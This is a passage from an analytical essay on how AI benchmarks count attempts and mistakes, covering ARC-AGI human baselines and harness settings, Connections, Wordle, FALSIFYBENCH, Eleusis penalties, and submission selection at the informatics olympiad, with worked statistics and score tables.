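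All these averages may understate what people can do. In the report, a person's "attempt" means looking at a task for more than five seconds, so someone who glanced at a puzzle and moved on could count as having failed it. The $5 bonus also gave people a reason to skip hard tasks. When ARC Prize later used the same bonus to test ARC-AGI-3, it excluded the sessions of a few participants who rushed through tasks in this way.

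Chollet and colleagues don't say whether testers learned that a first answer was wrong before giving a second. ARC Prize says the two-attempt bar matches the rules for AI, but a person who knew the first grid was wrong would have an advantage over a program that has to submit both grids at once. Some participants went back to tasks they hadn't solved, but they may have known their answers were wrong or may have left those tasks unfinished.

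### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. It kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, so the figure doesn't mean that any one person solved them all. The individual scores available for the first version, ARC-AGI-1, come from two people who took its private test and scored 97% and 98%.

A group can come close to 100% by this standard even if its members are far from perfect. If ten people each have a 60% chance of solving any given task, 99.8% of the tasks will have at least two solvers. A model with the same 60% chance scores about 60%, because it gets only one run. Comparing a model's score with the 100% figure therefore means comparing one test-taker with the combined results of a group.

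ARC Prize may also count some tasks as solvable by ordinary people when most people can't solve them. If only one person in ten can solve a task, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it, which is enough to meet the bar. If one person in five can solve it, the chance is 62%.

ARC Prize defends the bar as a way to show that each task is feasible. If two people without special training solved a puzzle, a model is unlikely to have failed because the puzzle was impossible. ARC Prize also listed the 60% average alongside the 100% figure in its launch announcement. The bar works well for showing feasibility, but a typical person doesn't reach 100%, so the 60% average is better for comparing models with typical people, even if it is somewhat low.

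### One run on 120 tasks

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* calls for a single run costing at most $10,000. For a test of 120 tasks, that is about $83 per task, covering both attempts. ARC Prize plots scores against cost, which it calculates from retail token prices, whatever the provider itself pays. By default, models get no extra tools such as code execution. If a model can't finish the test, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* counts the remaining tasks as wrong.

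A single run on 120 tasks leaves considerable uncertainty. At a score of 60%, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 120) = 0.045,

or about 4.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 51% to 69%. (Partial credit makes the error slightly smaller.)

This calculation treats the 120 tasks as a random sample of the puzzles ARC Prize might have used. A model's score might vary much less if it repeated the same 120 tasks. A model that always solves the same 72 tasks would score 60% every time, while the score of a model with a 60% chance of solving each task would vary by the full 4.5 points. One run isn't enough to tell these two cases apart. Averaging several runs would reduce the variation between runs, but only more tasks would reduce the error from the choice of puzzles.

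### Scores in late 2026

The table shows a selection of scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 17 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| November 10 | Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| November 9 | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 5 | Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
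| October 17 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

All five models score well above the human average of 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The top three are too close together to rank with confidence. GPT-6.2's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is two or three tasks, and the standard error for a score of 95.8% is about 1.8 points.

Programs in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, which have to run offline on limited hardware, have improved even faster. The 2025 winner scored 24% on the private tasks. ARC Prize released the 2026 results on December 4. Four teams passed 85%, and the best reached 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

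Training on similar puzzles may have contributed to the high scores. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colors, such as 3 for green, although the prompt did not name the benchmark or explain the code. The foundation concludes that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. Allowing a second attempt does not correct for this, because a model that has practiced on many similar puzzles needs less reasoning on either attempt.

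### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the single puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games have no instructions, so the player must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. Each game has several levels, which the player must complete in order.

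The benchmark has no guess budget in the earlier sense. A wrong move doesn't count as a failed attempt, but every move lowers the score once the player has used more of them than a human baseline. The baseline for a level comes from the people who completed it, ranked by how many actions they needed. ARC Prize takes the upper median, which is the third-best of four or five people. If h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the model took, the score for a completed level is

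S = min(1.15, h/a)².

Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason as long as it likes between moves without losing points. A model that matches the baseline number of actions gets 1, one that needs twice as many gets 0.25, and one that needs four times as many gets 0.0625. On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, a correct second guess earns as much as a correct first one.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with n levels, level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. If the model completes the first k levels, its score for the game is the smaller of these two numbers:

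- (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)
- (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Suppose a model completes three of five levels, using the baseline number of actions on the first, twice the baseline on the second and four times the baseline on the third. The weighted sum is 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625 = 1.6875, which is divided by 15 to give a score of 11.3%. If the model had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%.

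The first of the two numbers is a cap, which stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The paper gives 115% as the maximum for one level, but the printed formula squares 1.15, which allows 132%. In either case, the cap keeps a game's score from exceeding 100%.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that uses more than five times the human median number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a solution that slow would score only about 4% for the level. This is true if the model would have stayed slow on later levels. But a model stopped on level 2 of five also misses levels 3 to 5, which make up 80% of the game's score, and it might have played those well once it had worked out the rules.

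Luck matters less here than in a test with short answers. ARC Prize generally required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though it accepted easier introductory levels. Random play beats the first level of one game once in 355 tries.

A model can also succeed for a while with a wrong theory. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed the first level of a game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did. The second level required understanding the real mechanism, and the model never recovered. Its lucky first level earned very little credit, and it scored 2.04% on that game.

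### The dispute over harness settings

At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize used a simple harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves, because it wanted to test models without help designed for the task. It had seen a specially built harness raise Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but make no difference on another.

In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the simple harness was holding models back. It examined GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of 7.8%. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game repeatedly, with less and less of the earlier record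 available.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old messages, it used compaction, which summarizes the history when it gets too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens as before.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI chose settings to suit its own model, so the comparison isn't good evidence that its model was better. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons unequal, but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

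ARC Prize now reports two kinds of results. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own methods for preserving reasoning and compacting the history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a large difference between the two harnesses' results on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
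|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

With the Provider Adapter, the model did better with reasoning switched off than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness, and it cost less. (Every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's testing policy.)

A model needs fewer actions if it learns from earlier ones, which it can't do well if it has forgotten them. A low score with the Standard harness may therefore mean that the model can't work out the game or that it keeps poor notes. The Provider Adapter removes much of the second problem, but the score then depends on the provider's memory system as well as the model.

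GPT-6.2 also used the Provider Adapter when it scored 100% in November, according to Faisal. The rise from 0.5% in March therefore reflects both better models and a change in test conditions. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness shows that the models themselves had still improved a great deal.

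## Connections and other puzzle games with a limit on mistakes

Connections, a daily word game from *The New York Times*, shows 16 words that form four hidden groups of four. The player tries to find one group at a time. Unlike a program in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, the player learns after every guess whether it was right. A right guess removes its four words from the board. If three of the four chosen words belong together, the game displays "one away". The fourth mistake ends the game.

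The difficulty comes from words that seem to fit more than one group. *NYT-CONNECTIONS* (Loredo Lopez, McDonald and Emami, 2024) uses a puzzle containing "benchmark", "standard", "yardstick", "gauge" and "normal". All five words could describe a norm or a measure, but "normal" belongs with "dry", "oily" and "combination", which are types of skin.

### What each reply rules out

There are 1,820 ways to choose four words from 16, and four of these choices are right, so a random first guess succeeds once in 455 tries. The number of ways to sort all 16 words into four groups is

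16! / ((4!)⁴ × 4!) = 2,627,625.

The reply to the first guess rules out some of these arrangements. The table shows how many remain after each possible reply.

| Reply to the first guess | Chance, for a random guess | Arrangements left |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.2% | 5,775 |
| Wrong, but one away | 10.5% | 277,200 |
| Wrong, and not one away | 89.2% | 2,344,650 |

The number in the middle row is the product of three factors: 4 choices for the wrong word in the guess, 12 choices for its replacement, and 5,775 ways to divide the 12 words outside the corrected group into three groups. Without the hint, a wrong first guess would leave 2,621,850 possible arrangements, or 99.8% of the total, so almost all the information in a wrong guess comes from the hint.

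Each correct guess makes the next one easier. A random guess succeeds once in 165 tries when 12 words are left and once in 35 when eight are left. The last four words then have to form a group. The formula for independent attempts therefore doesn't apply. Even so, a random guesser that ignores the hints and may repeat itself solves only about one puzzle in 135,000 before its fourth mistake. If it had to give all four groups at once, it would solve one in 2.6 million.

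A player who understands the words considers far fewer arrangements, and the order of guesses then matters a lot. For example, a player may be sure about the skin types but see five candidates for the group of measures. Guessing the measures first gives a one-in-five chance of picking the right four, while guessing the skin types first removes "normal" from the board and leaves only the right four.

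GPT-4 made this mistake in a sample game on that puzzle, where it opened with "standard", "normal", "benchmark" and "gauge". In another sample it had eight words left and guessed "Kent", "Mass", "Mary" and "combination", explaining that all four had a religious connotation. The reply was "one away", which leaves 16 of the 35 possible arrangements. A player who knows the skin types needs no luck to choose among the 16, because "combination" has to make way for "wash". (The group consists of shortened names of US states.)

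### One attempt, four mistakes and a hint

Loredo Lopez and colleagues compared three versions of the game on 100 puzzles of medium difficulty. In the first, the player had one attempt to give all four groups. In the second, the player guessed one group at a time and learned only whether each guess was right. The third added the "one away" hint, as in the newspaper.

The paper describes the limit in the second and third versions as "up to four re-tries", and a caption gives players four chances. But under the prompt's rules, models could make three mistakes, and a fourth ended the game. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, says in an account of its own Connections study that players get five attempts.

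| Player | One attempt: puzzles solved | Four-mistake limit, no hint: groups found | Four-mistake limit, with hint: groups found | Change with the hint, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.3% | 56.0% | 60.7% | +4.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.0% | 23.75% | 28.5% | +4.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.0% | 36.75% | 40.25% | +3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.0% | 30.5% | 31.5% | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.0% | 35.5% | 34.75% | −0.75 |
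| GPT-4 | 4.0% | 35.5% | 32.5% | −3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 45.0% | 33.75% | −11.25 |
| Word-similarity program | 1.0% | 13.25% | 13.25% | 0 |

The word-similarity program is a baseline that groups words with similar meanings and penalizes groups that also resemble the leftover words. It imitates a player who picks the obvious grouping.

The scores rise steeply from the first column to the second, but the two columns are scored differently. With one attempt, a player got credit only for a complete solution. In the other two versions, each group found earned a quarter of the credit. If people who failed with one attempt had usually found one group, scoring by groups would have raised the human one-attempt score to 39.3 + 0.25 × 60.7, or 54.5%, almost the same as the 56.0% people reached with more guesses. The same assumption gives GPT-4o 31%, well below the 45% it scored with more guesses, so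 it may have gained more from the extra guesses than people did. The paper doesn't report group scores for the one-attempt version, which would be needed to confirm this.

The hint made little difference to the models. Three of them scored higher with it and three lower, and their average fell from 34.5% to 33.5%. Loredo Lopez and colleagues write that people improved "significantly" with hints, but their statistical tests compared people to the best model and the best model to the runner-up, not people with hints to people without them.

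The human results come from three people, who each played 50 games with one attempt and 25 games of each other version. The improvement from 56.0% to 60.7% is 14 more groups out of 300. If single-game scores have a standard deviation of about 40 points, the difference has a standard error of 6.5 points, which is larger than the improvement.

The choice of version also changes how far the models seem to lag behind people. The best model trails by 28 points with one attempt, 11 with several attempts and no hint, and 20 with the hint. The gap of nearly 30% reported in the abstract fits only the one-attempt version.

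Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not reliably help, and on harder puzzles a plain prompt often did better. NYU Tandon, however, reports that the same technique helped notably, though the models it tested still solved fewer than half the puzzles at best. Both studies used models from before long reasoning became standard.

### Regular players and newer models

Another early study, *Connecting the Dots* (2024), found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully solved 18% of games, while expert players did far better. The models did fairly well on groups based on meaning. They had more trouble with groups that required encyclopedic knowledge, used multiword expressions, or depended on both the form and the meaning of a word. Extra guesses help little with such gaps, because a model that doesn't know a phrase won't learn it from being told that a group is wrong.

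Lech Mazur's Connections benchmark scores a single attempt and also simulates the game as people play it. The simulation allows a comparison with the newspaper's players, who solve about 71% of puzzles. The three people in the earlier study solved at most 60.7%, since that is the share of groups they found with the hint.

The newspaper's players chose to play, and people who enjoy a word game and play it every day are probably better at it than average. The 71% figure therefore describes regular players better than it describes people in general. It is also best compared with results from the simulated game, because the same players would solve fewer puzzles if they had to give all four groups at once. In the earlier study, people did this correctly only 39% of the time.

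By mid-2026 models had largely caught up. In June, The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark leaders, put GLM-5.2 first on a Connections leaderboard for older models with 92.7%, ahead of Sherlock Think Alpha with 92.5%. Even if GLM-5.2 was allowed four mistakes, its score is well above the 71% for regular players, and if it was allowed only one attempt, its real lead is larger. Different puzzles could account for part of the gap. At scores this high, results that allow four mistakes would barely distinguish the best models, so the one-attempt score is more useful.

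### Guesses that serve as experiments

In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word and uses most of them to gather information. After each guess, the game marks which letters are in the right place and which belong elsewhere in the word. If the answer were one of 5,000 equally likely words, six guesses without this feedback would find it about once in 800 games.

With the letter feedback, GPT-5 won 94% of games on Snorkel AI's *SnorkelWordle*, a benchmark of 100 uncommon words that the company has since archived. GPT-4.1 won 62% and Llama 3.3 70B won 10.2%. In a sample game, Claude Opus 4 opened with "slate" because the word contains common letters, and it found the answer on its fourth guess. The opening word was almost certain to be wrong, but it was still a good use of one of its six guesses. A win on the second guess counts the same as a win on the sixth, so the win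 rate doesn't show how efficiently a model searched.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) lets the player choose between testing and guessing. The game adapts a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. The player sees three items, such as three kinds of vertebrate, that belong to a broader hidden category, such as animals. On each turn, it can either propose three more items and learn whether they fit, or guess the category and learn whether the guess is right. The game runs for up to 20 turns, and a wrong guess doesn't end it but uses one turn, as a test does.

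Suppose the player believes the category is vertebrates and proposes a horse, a frog and a trout. They fit, as any three vertebrates would, so the player learns nothing about whether the category is broader. It can find out by testing items outside its theory, such as a snail, a beetle and a spider, or by submitting "vertebrates" as an answer. A wrong answer rules out that exact theory, but if the snail, beetle and spider fit, they also show that the theory is too narrow. Testing outside the theory is usually the better experiment, but submitting the theory is better than another test that is bound to fit.

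A guess might also win the game outright. On the last turn, guessing is the only sensible move, because information is of no use once the game is over. The number of wrong answers in this game is therefore a poor measure of a model's judgment, since some of them may be reasonable experiments.

Bertolazzi and colleagues ran 12 models on 100 games. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the category in 75% of them. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without built-in reasoning, found it in 41%, more than the small reasoning models Qwen3.5-9B (21%) and GPT-5-Nano (12%).

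Models that mostly tested items they expected to fit did worse. Such tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without built-in reasoning. In a regression over 1,200 games, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of these tests was associated with about a one-third reduction in the odds of success. This is a correlation, and stronger models may be better at both testing and guessing.

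Each model also played the oracle, which answers the tests and judges the guesses, so a model that applied the categories poorly could answer its own tests wrongly or accept a wrong guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear effect of oracle errors on success, but they checked only one test and one guess per game, which would miss many errors.

The hidden category in these 100 games was always one of five (animal, artifact, body part, food or plant). A program with that list could guess one category per turn and win every game within five turns, if the oracle judged correctly. The models didn't have the list, so this doesn't explain their scores, but the guessing baseline is still 100%, above the best model's score. A limit of one or two guesses, separate from the limit on turns, would make the list much less useful.

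### Charging for wrong guesses

Instead of ending the task after a fixed number of mistakes, a benchmark can subtract points for each one. Kalai and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2025 for questions that a model may decline to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state. A model with probability p of being right expects to earn

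p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so it pays to answer only above the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.25 it is a third of a point, and blind guessing among four options then earns nothing on average. An ordinary benchmark has no penalty, which corresponds to t = 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

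Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, deducts points for wrong guesses in a benchmark based on the card game Eleusis. A secret rule determines which cards the game accepts, such as "only red cards" or "alternate between odd and even ranks". On each of up to 30 turns, the model plays a card and learns whether the rule allows it. The model also writes down its best theory and how confident it is, and may submit the theory as a formal guess. It loses 1 point for each turn of delay and 2 points for each wrong guess. A round ends early if the score reaches zero.

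If the model guesses now instead of one turn later, it saves 1 point if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. Guessing pays when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2,

so when p is above 2/3. This matches a penalty of 2 in the formula from Kalai and colleagues, where t/(1 − t) = 2 gives t = 2/3.

The threshold of 2/3 applies when the alternative is to wait one turn. If the model would need d more turns to become sure of its theory, guessing right immediately saves d points, and guessing is worthwhile when p is above 2/(2 + d). With four turns to wait, the threshold falls to 1/3. It falls further if learning that a theory is wrong stops the model from pursuing it. A model that guesses at 50% confidence, below the published threshold, may therefore be playing well.

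The benchmark has 26 rules, and each model played every rule three times. Gemini 3 Pro averaged the most points per round (17.3), followed by Claude Opus 4.5 (17.0) and Kimi K2 (16.2). Several models scored about 15 for quite different reasons.

| Model | Wrong guesses per round | Points lost to wrong guesses | Turns waited with the right theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.13 | 0.26 | 4.6 |
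| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.2 Pro almost never guessed wrong, but it lost 4.6 points a round by waiting, which is more than it would have lost by making two wrong guesses a round.

Hugging Face also rescored the same games without a penalty for wrong guesses, treating the theory each model wrote down on each turn as a guess. GPT-5.2 Pro gained more than 6 points, to finish above 21, while Kimi K2 gained less than 3 and stayed below 19.2. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore better at finding the rules, but Kimi K2 was better at deciding when to commit to a guess. Removing the penalty reversed the order of these two models but changed the overall ranking little. The rescoring only approximates a game without the penalty, because models might have played different cards if they had known that they would not lose points for mistakes.

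A penalty of this kind rewards a model for knowing how likely it is to be right, and most of the models were poor at this. When they reported 80% confidence, their theory was often right only about 20% of the time. At a true probability of 20%, guessing now instead of next turn lowers the score by 1.4 points on average (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4). Many models limited their losses by guessing only when they reported at least 80% confidence. Gemini 3 Flash, at its low reasoning setting, guessed only a third of the time even when it reported 90% confidence. This caution partly compensated for its overconfidence, so the score alone could make its confidence reports look more accurate than they were.

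### The hidden price of a limit

A limit on mistakes also penalizes each wrong guess, but the penalty changes as the guesses run out, whereas a fixed penalty is the same for every mistake. In the earlier example of three independent attempts with a 25% chance each, the chance of solving the task is 57.8% at the start, 43.8% after one wrong attempt and 25% after two. The first mistake therefore lowers the model's chance of success by 14 percentage points, the second by 19 and the third by 25.

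Whether the penalty for a wrong guess affects play depends on the player's other options. In Eleusis, a model can keep playing cards until it is more certain. In Connections, the player can only guess, so waiting gains nothing. Judgment matters mainly in choosing which group to try first, and a model can still do well without ever reporting its confidence.

As with the coin-flip and all-or-nothing models, the same solve rate can come from different skills. One model may identify every group immediately on 60% of Connections puzzles and fail the rest, while another may reach 60% only by recovering from its mistakes.

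To measure directly how well a model uses feedback, a tester could run the same puzzles twice with the same number of guesses and the same scoring. In one run the model would get a reply after every guess, and in the other it would submit all its guesses before getting any reply. In the COLING conference version of the experiment by Loredo Lopez and colleagues, the number of guesses, the replies and the scoring all change between the first two columns, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of replies. The second and third columns differ only in the "one away" hint, and the six models gained nothing from it on average.

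## The informatics olympiad: 50 submissions against 10,000

In programming contests, a model may generate thousands of programs and submit only a few. Pass@k can't describe this, because it treats every sample as submitted. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) therefore used n@k, the percentage of problems a system solves when it generates k samples per problem and submits n of them. They usually allowed AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for contest problems, 10 submissions per problem, so most of its scores are given as 10@k.

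The limit on n imitates the contest penalty for wrong submissions and stops a system from submitting programs until one passes the hidden tests. Li and colleagues also fix k, the number of samples, because scores rise with it. The system can choose its n submissions by any method that uses only information available to contestants, such as the example tests in the problem statement.

If the system chooses its submissions at random, the unsubmitted samples don't help, and n@k equals pass@n. With perfect selection, it submits a right answer whenever it has one, so n@k equals pass@k. For the Codex task with a 0.5% chance of success per sample, 10@100 would be 4.9% with random selection and 39% with perfect selection.

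AlphaCode first ran its programs on the example tests, which eliminated about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. A second model then wrote new test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this worked because correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways. With at most 10 submissions per problem, their best model solved 34.2% of problems kept out of its training data.

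Their data also show that when a model samples heavily, wrong programs can pass weak tests. They generated a million programs per problem and checked one accepted program by hand for each of 50 problems. With their original tests, 62% of the checked programs were wrong. Extra tests reduced this to 4%, though another 42% were correct but too slow.

### How the olympiad awards points

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for high school students. It has two five-hour sessions with three problems each. Each problem is worth 100 points, for a maximum of 600. Problems consist of subtasks, which may restrict the size or type of the input, so a slow or incomplete program can still earn points.

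Under the IOI 2026 rules, a program's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any of the subtask's test cases. A contestant's final score on the subtask is the highest from any of their submissions. In the rules' example, one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, and another earns 0 and 40. The contestant gets 30 + 40 = 70 points, although neither program scored more than 40 in total.

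Suppose subtask 1 is worth w₁ points and one program solves it with probability p₁, subtask 2 is worth w₂ points and has probability p₂, and so on. Ignoring partial credit within subtasks, the expected score from k independent submissions is

w₁(1 − (1 − p₁)ᵏ) + w₂(1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ) + …

If each submission has a 50% chance of earning 40 points on an easy subtask and a 1% chance of earning 60 points on a hard one, one submission earns 20.6 points on average, 50 earn 63.7, and 10,000 are practically certain to earn all 100. The extra submissions mainly help with the hard subtask.

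Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, at most one a minute until the last 15 minutes of the session. IOI 2025's *Contest Rules* set the same limits. After each submission, the grading system returns the score on every subtask. For a subtask that isn't fully solved, it also identifies one failed test case by number and gives the type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a timeout. A poor submission doesn't lower a contestant's score. The rules forbid contestants from using this feedback to reconstruct the test data and fit a program to it.

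### One system, three scores

OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 olympiad. It was a version of the reasoning model o1 with extra training in programming, and it had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the contestants. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, explains how it chose its submissions:

1. OpenAI prepared a separate version of the problem statement for each subtask, and the model generated 10,000 programs for each version.
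2. The model wrote programs to produce random test inputs, and others to check that the inputs obeyed the subtask's constraints. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checks accepted it, and collected 256 inputs in this way.
3. The system ran the candidates on these inputs and put programs with identical outputs in the same cluster.
4. It rated each program using a learned scoring function, its errors on the generated inputs and its failures on the public tests. A cluster's rating was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each one already submitted.
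5. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, rotating among the subtasks from the hardest down. When it solved a subtask, it moved on, and it discarded candidates for larger subtasks that disagreed with the solution.

The last step uses the official scores, so feedback helped o1-ioi choose among its programs but not write better ones.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three scores for this system.

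| Choice of submissions | Submissions per problem | Score | Corresponding n@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 156 | 50@50 |
| Selection strategy | 50 | 213 | 50@10,000 |
| Everything submitted | 10,000 | 362.14 | 10,000@10,000 |

(The 2025 paper also gives the number of samples as 10,000 per problem in one place, so k is uncertain by a factor of several.)

The random score of 156 is what the model would average if it generated 50 programs and submitted them all. The score of 213 measures the model and the selection strategy together, under the contest's limit. The score of 362.14 shows how many points were available among the candidates. Selection recovered 57 of the 206 points between the random score and the maximum, or 28%. Those 57 points include some luck, since 156 is an average and 213 comes from a single live run.

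A perfect selector would have needed only ten submissions to score 362.14 points. OpenAI published the ten programs behind that score, with at most two for any problem. On a problem called Sphinx, one program earned half credit on every subtask, for 50 points, and another fully solved the first three subtasks, for 43. Together they earned 43 points plus half of the remaining 57, or 71.5. The model could therefore write programs worth a gold medal, but the system could not reliably select them.

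Only the score of 213 can fairly be compared with human medalists' scores. It put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal. The score of 362.14 is slightly above the gold threshold of about 360, but it took 10,000 submissions per problem, and the contestants who set that threshold had 50. At one submission a minute, 10,000 would take almost a week. The score of 156 is too low for this comparison because contestants also test their programs and choose what to submit.

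Results from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, suggest that simple selection provides much of the full strategy's benefit. With 10 submissions per problem in simulated contests, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214.

### Checking before submitting

OpenAI later ran o3, a more capable reasoning model, on the same six problems. It scored 395.64 within the 50-submission limit, well above the gold threshold. For each problem, the model saw the full statement and generated 1,024 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. OpenAI did not write separate prompts for subtasks or cluster the programs.

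o3 now did part of the selection inside each sample. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program, slow but simple, that tried every possibility. It then ran both on small inputs and compared the outputs. In OpenAI's example, the inputs were random strings of up to four letters. If the outputs differ, the model can try to fix its program before handing it in, so a larger share of its samples should be right.

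OpenAI concludes that these learned checks replaced the hand-built pipeline. They were enough for o3 to pass the gold threshold, but OpenAI did not report a score for 50 random o3 samples, which would show how much its selection rule contributed. OpenAI also ran the test after the contest, though the problems were newer than the model's training data and OpenAI searched that data for copies of them.

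Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) compared rules for selecting which programs to submit in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. They had gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, generate 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad. They then used each rule in the table to choose at most 50 of these programs to submit per problem.

| Selection rule | Score |
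|---|---|
| Random | 300.10 |
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Clusters whose outputs are most common | 314.22 |
| Tournament between clusters (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

GenCluster represents each cluster by the program with the longest reasoning. A language model compares pairs of these programs, and the first submissions come from the clusters that win the most comparisons. The score exceeded the gold threshold of 438.3 by only 8 points, in a single run.

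Starting with the largest clusters, as AlphaCode had done, was no better than chance. Correct programs are rare on problems this hard, so the largest cluster often contains programs that share the same mistake. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning, a rule close to the one OpenAI used for o3, did worse than chance. The rule was still useful for choosing a representative within each cluster. When Samadi and colleagues chose the representatives at random instead, the tournament's score fell to 406.49.

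### The 2025 and 2026 contests

In 2025, OpenAI entered the olympiad's online AI track with the same time limit and 50 submissions as the human contestants. Its score of 533.29 would have put it behind five of the 330 humans, the best of whom scored 591.23. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), OpenAI used several general-purpose models, none trained for the contest. Another model and a basic heuristic chose which programs to submit. OpenAI did not disclose how many programs it generated.

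A later result on the 2025 problems is harder to compare with the contestants' scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points with up to 2,000 samples and 507.66 with up to 5,000. The system worked in rounds, and the model received the official verdicts from earlier rounds. The paper describes this as following the official rules, but it allows up to 50 rounds per subtask, while the olympiad's submission limit applies to the whole problem. If every round included a submission, the system could exceed the limit on a problem with several subtasks.

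Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues tested NVIDIA's Ultra-CC during the 2026 olympiad (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). They kept to the contestants' limits on time and submissions and did not use the internet. The run was unofficial, and the organizers did not supervise it. Ultra-CC scored 535.4, above the gold threshold of 361.12. The human champion, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 in a field of nearly 400 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026).

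Ultra-CC made five rounds of 10 submissions per problem, choosing them from 200 programs in each of the first four rounds and from 1,000 in the last. After each round, the model received the best score so far on every subtask and three of its earlier programs, and used them to write new ones. Ficek and colleagues later ran a standard version of this method five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72, but its lowest score was 495.0, just below the champion's, so this system was likely but not certain to beat the best human.

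Repeated rounds with feedback raised Ultra-CC's score on the 2025 problems. With 200 programs and 10 submissions per problem, it scored 343.9. Submitting all 200 would have earned about 505. After five rounds with feedback, it scored 502.0 with only 50 submissions, though it had also generated five times as many programs.

All the systems in the next table submitted at most 50 programs per problem.

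| Olympiad | System | Programs generated | Score | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, live | o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 213 | about 360 |
| 2024, afterward | o3 | 1,024 per problem | 395.64 | about 360 |
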